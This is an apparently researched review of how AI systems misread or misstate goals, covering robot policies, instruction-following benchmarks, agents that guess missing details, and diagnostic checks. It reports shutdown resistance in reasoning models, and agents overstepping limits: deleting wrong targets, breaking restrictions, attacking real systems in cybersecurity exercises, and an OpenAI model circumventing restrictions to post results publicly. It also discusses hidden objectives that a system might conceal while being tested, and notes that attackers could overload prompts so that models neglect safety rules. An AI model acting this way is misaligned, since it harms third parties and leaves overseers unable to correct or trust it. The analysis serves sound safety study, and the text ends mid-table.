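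Li and colleagues used a similar check to test a possible remedy. They trained the original OpenVLA further on 210 phrasings of its ten Spatial tasks, and the 38-point loss from paraphrases disappeared. The same amount of extra training on the original wording left a loss of 32 points, so the remedy depended on the varied wording. Success with wrong instructions stayed below 3%, which shows that the policy still relied on its instructions.

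Li and colleagues measured an average over many paraphrases, while Watts and Cui searched for the most sensitive cases. Their results can both be true, even though Watts and Cui's π0 had also trained on rewordings and still showed large swings. The average loss can be near zero even when one phrase gains 61 points and another loses 30.

### What does the robot do when a paraphrase fails?

The robot told to "switch on the hot plate" failed 98% of the time, but that figure doesn't show what it did instead. LIBERO's Goal scene contains both a stove and a plate, so a policy that recognised the word "plate" might have competently moved the plate, which would be a misread goal. Or the arm might have hovered uselessly because the phrase was unfamiliar. That would be a capability failure, even though the robot can turn on the stove.

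Kim and colleagues come closest to answering this question. For each task, they averaged the paths of the robot's hand in successful runs and measured how far each failed run strayed from that average, allowing for differences in speed. They counted a failure as an execution error, such as a fumbled grasp, if the run stayed as close to the average as the successful runs had, and as a planning error otherwise. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were planning errors, depending on the policy.

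The measurements don't establish their inference that the policies had misidentified the task and were heading for the wrong targets, because an arm that wanders around or never leaves its starting position is also far from the successful path. The results do show that the robots rarely failed by attempting the right movement and botching the end, but pursuing another object and stalling both count as planning errors.

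Researchers could probably separate the two using the existing data. Since the Goal group has only ten tasks, they could compare each failed run with the usual paths for the other nine. A close match would suggest that the robot had carried out the wrong task. Kim and colleagues classified each run by comparing it only with the correct task's path.

The other studies leave the question open too. Watts and Cui report how often the robot succeeded with each wording, not which object it went for when it failed. Li and colleagues also report success rates for their paraphrases. Wang and colleagues had not labelled individual episodes, so they decline to say why runs failed. Fei and colleagues did observe robots going for the wrong object, but only after changing the goal itself.

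A robot that fails on a paraphrased instruction may behave differently from one that fails on a swapped target. In the swap tests, each scene had one well-practised target for the robot to fall back on. The Goal scene has ten practised tasks, so an unfamiliar phrase might lead the robot to attempt any of them or none. To find out, researchers would need to record which object the robot reaches for after each paraphrase, as Jiang and colleagues did for target swaps.

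## Do capable language models still misread what they are asked to do?

Robot policies learn to follow instructions from demonstrations that cover a limited number of tasks and phrases. Large language models train on far more text, and developers then train them to follow instructions on almost any subject. As one would expect, they misread instructions less often than robot policies do. Newer models handle rewording much better than older ones did, and most problems now arise when a request contains dozens of rules or the user leaves out something important.

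### Early examples

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression contained exactly two unknown letters, and the model asked the user for both values before giving the answer. The prompt also said to give the answer once all the values were known. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

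Gopher could evidently do the sum, so this wasn't a capability failure. The ten examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer", and Gopher's behaviour matched the second, unintended goal. Since the goal came entirely from the prompt, this is a fairly clear case of a language model misreading a goal, though a harmless one.

Their other example is less certain. OpenAI had used human ratings to train InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues suspected that most of the training questions had been harmless, so "give an informative answer" would have earned the same ratings as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If the raters preferred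 answers like this one, the ratings were at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right.

The older GPT-3 failed in a different way. It responded to the same question with a series of similar questions, including how to get away with murder, as if the request had been the start of a list. InstructGPT read the request correctly but should not have helped with it.

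### Barnett's argument and the reply

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its risks, thinks the behaviour of language models counts against an older worry. By his account, many AI safety theorists around 2015 expected developers to give a general AI system one specific goal, perhaps as a formula in code, which it would pursue literally, and they worried that any small flaw in the goal could be disastrous. In a common example, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible does so at the expense of people and the environment.

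Barnett points out that when someone asks a language model for help, it usually does what they meant rather than following a dangerously literal reading of their request. He concludes that the worry about such literal readings was misguided, at least for current language models.

The obvious reply is that the worry was always that a very intelligent system would surely understand what people meant by "make paperclips" but might not act on that understanding. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, the assistant knows that she would prefer video calls, but it still tries to book a restaurant and misleads her about the risk of infection to get her to agree.

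Barnett accepts that people expected such systems to understand English, but he claims that language models also do what users mean. That is a good answer to anyone who says the models merely understand what users mean. It is a weaker answer to the relocation objection, because the imaginary assistant also did what its user wanted until circumstances changed. Everyday success doesn't show whether a model acts on what people mean or has habits that usually produce the same result. Researchers can learn more by rewording a request, adding many rules or leaving out information, and then checking what the model does.

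### Rewording and reformatting a request

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 46 older and newer models on a test built from IFEval, a popular set of 541 requests whose requirements a program can check. One such request is for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. A language model wrote nine variants of each request. Three changed only the wording, three added a compatible request, such as a blank line between paragraphs, and three slightly changed the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450".

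A model got credit for a group of prompts only if it succeeded on every one:

| Prompts in the group | GPT-3.5 Turbo (late 2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 61.6% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rewordings | 48.4% | 90.4% |
| Original and three with an extra request | 41.0% | 86.5% |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 37.8% | 88.7% |
| All ten | 27.9% | 78.4% |

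GPT-3.5 Turbo failed at least one rewording for 21% of the requests it had handled correctly in their original form. For GPT-5, the figure was 6%. Sensitivity to wording had therefore fallen a lot by 2025 but had not disappeared.

Many of the remaining failures are probably not misreadings. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, a small model, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures. A model that understands 600 almost certainly understands 610, so it more likely has trouble controlling how much it writes, which is an error of execution. Most models also handled pure rewordings better than variants that changed what they had to do.

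Layout used to matter a great deal too. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. Eliav then gave five more recent models lists of rules for writing a short essay, laid out as plain text, prose, a table or markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullet points). With 40 or 80 rules, four of the five models followed the rules about equally well in every layout, within 2.5 points of their result with plain text. The contrast is large, but the two experiments used different tasks, so they don't measure progress directly.

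The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 18 points lower with prose than with plain text at 40 rules. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only what looked like the end of the model's private check of the rules. This was a serious failure, but the model doesn't seem to have misread what the user wanted.

### Following many rules at once

The number of rules mattered far more than the layout. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of its essays when there were 10 rules, 75.0% when there were 20 and 23.8% when there were 40. With 80 rules it never obeyed them all, and the best of the other four models did so in 1.9% of its essays. The paper has a single author, Eliav, and has not been peer reviewed, but a program checked every rule, so the scores don't depend on anyone's judgement.

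All-or-nothing scoring makes the decline look steeper than it is. If a model followed each rule 96.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 40 in only 24% of its essays, which is about how often Sonnet 5 did. That model would follow all the rules on a 10-rule list only 70% of the time, but Sonnet 5 did much better. So Sonnet 5 seems to follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. The mix of rules can't explain this, because the five hardest rules made up half of the 10-rule list but only an eighth of the 40-rule list.

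*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports a lower limit of five or six simultaneous constraints, beyond which all 15 models tested became unreliable. Models failed constraints on the structure of a text twice as fast as constraints on its words, so the number of rules a model can handle probably depends on the kind of rule.

Stronger models' scores do fall less on the same test as constraints are added. *LIFT* (2026) keeps the number of constraints on one section of a document fixed and adds more to the other sections. With each increase, GPT-5 nano, a small model, lost 5.5% of its score, while GPT-5.5 lost only 1.5% and Kimi K3 lost almost nothing.

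A model can also lose track of rules that leave nothing to misunderstand. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, on meaningless text with a list of rules that each replaced one word with another. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules before it got more than 5% of the replacements wrong.

Long conversations have a similar effect. Kutomanov's review of earlier research describes a 2026 benchmark, SEQUOR, in which models had to keep to a user's constraints for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. In a 2024 experiment with conversations of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models had apparently lost track of requirements they could follow, since repetition would probably have helped less if they had misunderstood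 them.

A model that drops one rule in forty is usually still doing the task, unlike the robot that went for the ketchup. But dropping a rule can be as bad as misreading the task if the rule was a safeguard. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* warns that an attacker could deliberately overload a prompt so that the model neglects its safety rules.

### Guessing what the user left out

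People often leave things out of instructions because they seem too obvious to mention. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro, so she expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. She may want to see both, but she doesn't say so because she thinks every route includes them. The system knows about the metro and sends her that way, so she sees neither.

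Tulli and colleagues use "bottleneck" to mean a place that every successful route must pass through. They model a person's unstated wishes as bottlenecks on the person's map that may not be bottlenecks on the system's map. This suggests that greater capability could make the problem worse, since a more capable system can reach the stated goal by more routes that the user never thought of.

An agent that lacks information can guess, ask or stop. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask. They took tasks from three benchmarks, covering tool use, simulated office work and software repair, and deleted one or two pieces of information from each task to make 285 variants. A variant might omit which dataset to use, for example, or what counts as a "top" customer. Agents could question a simulated user, played by another language model that had the missing details.

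| Model | Asked in tool-use trials | Asked in office trials | Asked in software trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 had solved all the original tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts. On versions with missing information, it solved 42% when it could not ask questions and 74% when it could.

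An agent can often work out what is missing from a software task by reading the code, but that may not fully justify Sonnet 4.5's low figure for software. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete software tasks whether or not it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% on the same tasks by asking, so some of the missing details were evidently worth asking about.

GPT-5.2 also asked unnecessary questions. A language model reviewer found them in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These questions resemble Gopher's "What's 6?", though an unnecessary question is more forgivable when something is missing.

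The drops in success are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that the models could solve when given all the details, and they picked half of the tool-use variants because agents had always failed them without the missing details. How often an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user. Over 300 tool-use trials, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive.

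Vague wording may be worse than leaving information out entirely. Pu and colleagues note that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail completely could make its absence easier to notice.

### When a wrong guess does damage

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents that can delete things handle vague instructions. They ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each task had 32 versions of the instruction, but the environment and the correct action stayed the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or one that other people relied on. A vague version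 might refer only to "the old one" when several things fitted the description. The agents could act without asking anyone to confirm.

Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing, did more than the task required, or both in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs. The paper describes these percentages in one place as shares of all runs and in another as shares of the runs in which the agent acted. Vaguely specified targets were the main cause of wrong-target errors. Even when the instruction indicated that a mistake would spread to other people's systems and could not be undone, the agents were almost as likely to act.

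Most of these instructions were deliberately vague, so the rates don't apply to everyday requests. But the situation is plausible, since Ji and colleagues base the tasks on documented incidents, software flaws and the behaviour of real tools.

### Missing goals and missing limits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared different kinds of gaps in the instructions for the same tasks. They adapted 48 tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the other six, the goal, the background information or the restrictions on what the agent could do were either ambiguous or missing. They tested five 2026 models in each of four harnesses, which are programs that manage what a model sees and run its tools. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

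| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The first row supports Barnett. When the instructions stated the restrictions clearly, agents kept to them in almost every run.

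The zero in the last row is partly a result of how the test works, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against restrictions that the agents had never received. The ambiguous restrictions are a fairer test. In one scheduling task, the instructions banned the use of clearly secret material but described tools for reading people's profiles as resources for the job. Across all the tasks with ambiguous restrictions, agents finished nearly as often as before but broke the intended restrictions in more than half the runs.

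Agents also asked about missing restrictions much less often than about missing goals. Nobody answered their questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated how answers might have helped by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the same system's average result on the complete task. This raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, so agents must have asked in at least 24% of those runs. It raised success by only 3.2 points when the restrictions were missing. If the runs with questions were otherwise typical, agents asked in about 4% of the runs with missing restrictions.

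An agent is likely to notice a missing goal because it can't start without one. But if it has a clear goal and no stated limits, it can finish the task without noticing that the limits are missing. The user may not notice either, because the finished work can look exactly as it should.

### Do stronger models handle gaps better?

In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often of the five models when the instructions were complete. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they had the lowest success rates, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest, at 24.8%, ahead of the larger V4 Pro at 19.5%.

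The models stayed in the same order when the researchers gave them credit for asking questions, even though an agent that stopped to ask got no answer and usually failed the task. Greater caution therefore doesn't seem to explain where the GPT models ranked. The harness affected how often agents asked more than the model did. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs with a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Whether an agent asks therefore depends on more than how well its model understands language.

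It is hard to say whether agents are getting better at this, because neither Huang and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues tested older generations of models on their incomplete tasks. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, could compare models from different years on the same rewordings.

These results are compatible with Barnett's observation that language models usually do what people mean. In a conversation, the user can often correct a wrong guess about something unsaid with one more message, and may hardly remember it as a mistake. Pu and colleagues point out that agents on long tasks work with little supervision and that every question they ask interrupts somebody. An agent may therefore take many further steps based on a wrong guess before anyone notices it.

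## How can a badly stated goal be told from a misread one?

Suppose an office manager wants an AI agent to archive last year's invoices, and something else happens. The fault could lie at any of the three steps between her intention and the agent's behaviour:

- The goal was misstated. She typed "this year's invoices" by mistake, and the agent archived those.
- The goal was misread. She typed the right words, but the agent took "archive" to mean "delete".
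- The agent read the goal correctly and didn't follow it. It reported that it had to archive last year's invoices and then left them where they were.

An agent may read a goal correctly and still not follow it. It may be unable to carry the goal out, which is a capability failure. Or it may competently do something else, like the imaginary assistant that knew a woman would prefer video calls but still tried to book a restaurant. A hidden objective could cause this second kind of failure.

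A misstated goal doesn't always lead to a bad result, because an agent that reads it well can sometimes correct it. If the manager types "this year's" when she means "last year's", the agent might notice that this year's accounts are still open and either ask her about it or archive last year's invoices instead.

### Three checks

Three checks can help locate the fault. They are easiest to explain with the agent that deletes a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop.

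The first check is to show the request to several competent people who know what the agent knew but not what it did, and ask them what they would do. If most would delete the files, the user misstated the goal. If they disagree, the request is vague. If almost all would keep the files, as seems likely here, the fault is probably in the agent.

The next step is to reword the request without changing its meaning, for instance to "tidy up my desktop", and run both versions many times. If the agent deletes the files only under the old wording, it can do the job and must have misread that wording. If it deletes them under both, it may have misread both versions, or the wording may have no influence on it, which a target swap can test.

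A final test is to ask the agent what the request requires before it acts. If it says it should delete everything, it has misread the request. If it says it should arrange the files and keep them all, but then deletes them, it has stated the goal correctly and failed to follow it.

This restatement check is the least reliable of the three. An agent may give the answer its listener expects, and its network may use different parts to explain an instruction than to act on it. In the target-swap tests on robots, researchers could recover the name of the requested object from the network's activations while the arm reached for another object.

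### The checks applied to shutdown resistance

Researchers have run something close to all three checks on language models that avoid being shut down. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could finish. One possible explanation was a hidden objective of self-preservation.

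Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. In the last version, the model received no warning during the problems and only had to accept a shutdown afterwards.

| Instructions about shutdown | Complied |
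|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

In the first version, the user asked for answers to all the problems without mentioning a shutdown. Many people would then try to save their work, so by the human-reader check, the instructions are mostly to blame. The second version is harder to judge because, although "must comply" sounds clear, a reader might still wonder whether there was time to submit the answers first.

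Stating the priority raised compliance from 84% to 100%. The new sentence counts as a paraphrase only if a human reader would have understood the priority from "must comply" alone. In that case, the model had misread or neglected the original instruction. Otherwise, the new sentence supplied something the user had left out. The researchers favour the second explanation and attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions.

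The new version also included an instruction to keep asking for problems. Sometimes the model had done nothing after the warning because it mistook inaction for the way to accept a shutdown. The researchers counted these runs as failures under their strict definition.

The model's written reasoning can serve as a rough version of the restatement check. Whenever the model failed to comply after being told that it must, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least not lose its progress. In 89% of these failures, its reasoning also included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. If the written reasoning accurately reflects why the model acted, this looks more like a wrong guess about what the user wanted than deliberate disobedience.

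A commenter on the post disputes that ambiguity explains the results. The commenter argues that the model noticed that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, but that this was too weak a reason to override an explicit instruction not to avoid it. One of the researchers replied that following instructions and trying to finish the task would explain all the results, without a general drive for self-preservation.

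The experiment cannot fully settle this, because the new sentence made the instruction both clearer and more forceful. It would have worked whether the model had misread the instruction or had understood it but given it too little weight. A better test would clarify the instruction without adding force, perhaps by mentioning that nobody needed the remaining answers.

Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instruction were less successful. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of increasingly clear prompts. The last gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", and a human reader would find little ambiguity in it. Clearer prompts reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't eliminate it.

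Google DeepMind's wording eliminated resistance in two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. In their own test, the researchers found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than theirs. If the two sets of prompts mean roughly the same thing, the difference in results points to how the models read them.

Even the position of an instruction can affect whether a model obeys it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Moving the instruction hardly changes its meaning, and people would normally expect a standing instruction to matter at least as much as one in a user's message.

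### When there is no single correct reading

If a user tells an agent to delete "the old one" and several things fit that description, competent readers will disagree about what to delete. The agent can't misread the request in the usual sense, because the request has no correct reading. The user should have been more precise, and the agent should probably have asked.

It can also be unclear what counts as the specification and what counts as part of the system. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider an assistant that infers from Alice's choices what she likes. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

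The researchers prove that a common method of learning rewards can confuse the two cases. The method assumes people choose whatever is most rewarding in itself, but people also choose things for what they lead to. Under a simple model of such choices, the method learns to reward each situation for the future benefits it brings, and so treats means as ends.

Their main example shows how much damage a small error of this kind can do. Suppose an agent waits 15 steps on average for an opportunity, spends one step on preparation that is worth −1, and then gets a result worth 20. This cycle earns 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives preparation +1.5 because it leads to something good. Under that function, the cycle earns about 1.26 per step, but preparing forever earns 1.5. The agent therefore never stops preparing, and the person loses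 a point at every step.

For goals given at runtime, it seems most sensible to draw the boundary between misstating and misreading where the person's own input ends. Alice only made a choice, and the system drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the goal was misread. It would count as misstated if the boundary were drawn around the planner alone, because the planner followed the reward function perfectly.

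Some people favour building AI systems that follow instructions, partly because giving them the right values is difficult. Critics reply that nobody wants a system that does literally what they say, and that what people mean depends on what they value. A system that understood someone's values perfectly and reliably acted on them would in effect share those values, so building it would still require giving it the right values.

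Supporters of instruction-following accept that doing it perfectly would require a perfect understanding of values, but they argue that it tolerates mistakes much better than trying to build in the right values directly. The user can add as much detail as she likes, and the system can ask questions or check its plan with her before doing anything she might hate.

Knowing a person well may not determine what she means. Suppose someone who keeps trying to quit smoking asks for cigarettes. One could say that she really wants to smoke and the attempts to quit are the mistake, or that she really wants to quit and the request is the mistake. Even a request for coffee is open to interpretation, since a system could take it as a reason to improve the person's sleep until she no longer wanted coffee.

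The supporters seem right about most everyday requests, because nearly everybody agrees on what fetching a coffee involves. For a request like "do whatever is best for me", the human readers would have to judge the speaker's values themselves, so their answers might be better evidence about the readers than about the system.

### Scoring the behaviour with the specification

If the specification is a reward function, one can use it to score both what the system did and what the person wanted. In the preparation example, the learned function scores endless preparation above the cycle the person wanted, so the function is wrong. In the earlier example of the compressed reward function, the user's function scored the cell the agent chose below the one next to it, so the agent had misread the function.

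Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* applies the same test to the reward function used in training. When a system competently does something undesirable and the function gives that behaviour a high reward, the function is at fault, which Ngo calls outer misalignment. If the function gives the behaviour a low reward, the failure is inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization. Ngo points out that this test requires scoring behaviour in situations the function wasn't designed for. When those situations are very different from training, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the function to them.

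Shah and colleagues had trouble telling whether InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store came from a badly stated goal or a misread one, because the reward was based on human ratings rather than a formula they could check. They suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model had misgeneralized, and if not, the ratings were at fault. If the ratings were inconsistent, as one of the developers suspected, the question may have no single answer. They expect such questions to get harder as systems become more complex.

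Ngo also suggests looking at what caused the behaviour instead of how it scores. If correcting a few training rewards would have prevented it, the rewards were at fault. If the system would have learned the wrong goal under almost any rewards, the problem is the learning method's bias towards some solutions over others. The rewards and this bias always both contribute, so he offers the test only as a rough guide.

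The same reasoning doesn't work for instructions given at runtime, because the fact that a speaker could easily have prevented a failure is weak evidence that she caused it. The robot that failed to turn on the stove would have succeeded if the instruction had said "stove" instead of "hot plate", but there was nothing wrong with asking it to switch on the hot plate.

For more capable future systems, Ngo prefers to define a policy's goals as the network's internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with how highly the policy values those outcomes. A policy without such representations would be neither aligned nor misaligned. This definition could in principle distinguish a robot that is pursuing the salad dressing from one that is repeating a memorised movement, but researchers would first have to find the representations.

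Some people object that "misgeneralization" is the wrong word for some of the cases it covers. A system may have learned a concept of happiness that matches ours in training but differs from it elsewhere. Or it may never have used such a concept, and instead had a mixture of other goals that happened to produce the same behaviour. People who use contraception haven't misapplied a concept of genetic fitness, because they were never trying to maximise it. Defenders of the word reply that it describes only how behaviour compares with what the designers intended, as when a programmer says her software did the wrong thing.

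The term "misread" has the same weakness. An agent that takes "red" to mean the north room has a definite but wrong interpretation of its instruction, while a robot that grasps at the air where a bottle used to stand may hardly be using its instruction at all. Correcting the robot's idea of "bottle" would probably not help, because it needs to learn to use the instruction.

### Honest mistakes

For Paul Christiano, a misread goal is not necessarily a sign of misalignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. A system that buys someone apples because it believes she likes them is still aligned even if she prefers oranges, because it adopted the wrong goal while trying to do what she wanted. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

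An aligned system should also try to judge well when to ask. Christiano suggests that it weigh how important the choice is to the person, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It may get this wrong too, for example by failing to realise that the person wouldn't mind an interruption.

Christiano's distinction depends on what a system is "trying" to do, while the test that Shah and colleagues use looks only at the goal that its behaviour serves. A system that buys apples because it wrongly thinks a person wants them behaves just like one that buys apples whatever people want, until someone tells it that the person prefers oranges. Distinguishing the two is useful because the second system is much more worrying. But Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "trying" to AI systems, or how to define what a person wants.

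### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Inverse reward design is a way for a system to allow for its designer's mistakes. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. They compare this to conversation, where we usually infer from "some of the apples are red" that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

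In one example, Alice designs a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, and it doesn't occur to her to penalise lava. A robot that takes the function literally may later drive into lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward function the better its results are in her test environment:

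P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × U).

Here U is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in that environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing the stated reward. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true reward from the stated one.

Suppose Alice can give her robot either a function that penalises grass or one that ignores it. In her test environment, the first leads to a route over dirt, and the second leads to an equally long route across three squares of grass. With β = 1, if each square of grass really lowers the true reward by 1, she chooses the penalty with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. If grass has no effect on it, she is equally likely to choose either function. A robot that starts with even odds and receives the penalty should therefore be about 66% confident that grass matters (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5)).

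The test environment had no lava, so a penalty for lava would have made no difference there. The lack of a penalty in Alice's reward function is therefore no evidence that lava is safe, and the robot still considers lava as likely to be safe as dangerous. If it then plans for the worst reward function it still considers plausible, it avoids the lava. Simulated robots that used this approach entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally, though the problem was harder when the robot first had to classify the terrain.

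Whether a goal was misstated or misread may depend on how the robot is supposed to interpret it. Alice's function is misstated if the robot is supposed to take it literally. But if the robot is supposed to consider what she had tested, the function and that context give it enough information to be careful, and a robot that drives into lava has misread the function.

The approach has drawbacks. The robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it to need to ask the designer further questions. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method also requires knowing which reward functions the designer could have chosen and how the agent would have behaved under each. People rarely provide anything like this when they type an instruction. The agent also needs a model of how designers make mistakes, and if that model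 is wrong, the agent can misread a good reward function.

### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents that AI companies disclosed in July 2026 show how hard it can be to classify a failure afterwards. In both, the company reporting the failure had also built the system.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Anthropic tested its Claude models by having them break into fictional targets. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look. A misconfiguration left the internet available. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations.

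A competent human reader would probably have believed the prompt too, at first. In that sense the goal was misstated, since the instructions misdescribed the situation and left out an important limit. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it adds that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp.

That explanation gets weaker once the models had evidence that their targets were real. Each of the three models involved responded differently:

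- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised otherwise, so this looks like a misreading of the situation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway.

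In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which would be a misreading of the task's limits. Anthropic's general analysis attributes all of the continued attacks to this assumption, but its description of the incident doesn't mention it for the other two runs. In those, it is unclear whether the model misread the limits or understood them and continued anyway.

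Rerunning a task with a clearer prompt could help distinguish a badly stated goal from a misread one. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope, but it doesn't report rerunning the exercises with such a prompt.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for long periods. The company had it work on a public benchmark and instructed it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. But the benchmark's instructions were for participants to post their results publicly, and the model did so after spending an hour finding a way around restrictions meant to prevent it.

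The word "only" leaves little doubt about the restriction, and most people would give their employer's instruction priority over a benchmark's general rules. The human-reader check therefore suggests that OpenAI did not misstate the goal. The model may instead have misread which instruction took priority, or understood the restriction and overridden it.

The model may also have lost track of the restriction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better helped them stay aligned for longer. Forgetting would be a capability failure, since the model could have read the instruction correctly at the start. But the model spent an hour getting around restrictions that were themselves a sign it wasn't supposed to post publicly, which makes forgetting a somewhat less likely explanation.

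OpenAI doesn't describe the model's reasoning about the Slack instruction. For another incident, it reports that the model described its actions as a way around a security check, so the model must have noticed the check. In the Slack case, researchers could rerun the task in a closed environment and repeat the instruction shortly before the model was ready to post. If the reminder stopped it from posting publicly, forgetting would be the more likely explanation. If it still posted publicly, they could remove the benchmark's request for public results to see whether the conflict between the two instructions had been the cause.

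## Are misread goals easier to detect than hidden objectives?

Misread goals are probably easier to detect in most cases, because the agent's behaviour can be checked against a recorded request. If a user asks for the red key and the agent brings the blue one, the request and the result are both in the log. In CoinRun, the agent had learned to go right instead of to reach the coin, but that objective wasn't written down anywhere, so the researchers had to think of moving the coin before they could see that anything was wrong.

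When a system has a goal input, testers also know what to vary, as in the target-swap tests on robots. To find a hidden objective, they have to guess which feature of the world it concerns, and they have no list of features to work through.

The comparison also depends a lot on whether the system conceals its objective. A system that merely misreads its instructions has no reason to behave differently when someone is watching. A capable system with a hidden objective might, since behaving well in tests could let it pursue the objective later. But some objectives are hidden only because people haven't noticed them yet, as with the CoinRun agent, which concealed nothing.

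### How many tests does it take?

Suppose a system misreads a fraction p of the goals that users give it, and a tester tries n goals drawn independently from the same mix. The chance that the system reads all of them correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one misreading is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number.

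| Misreading rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
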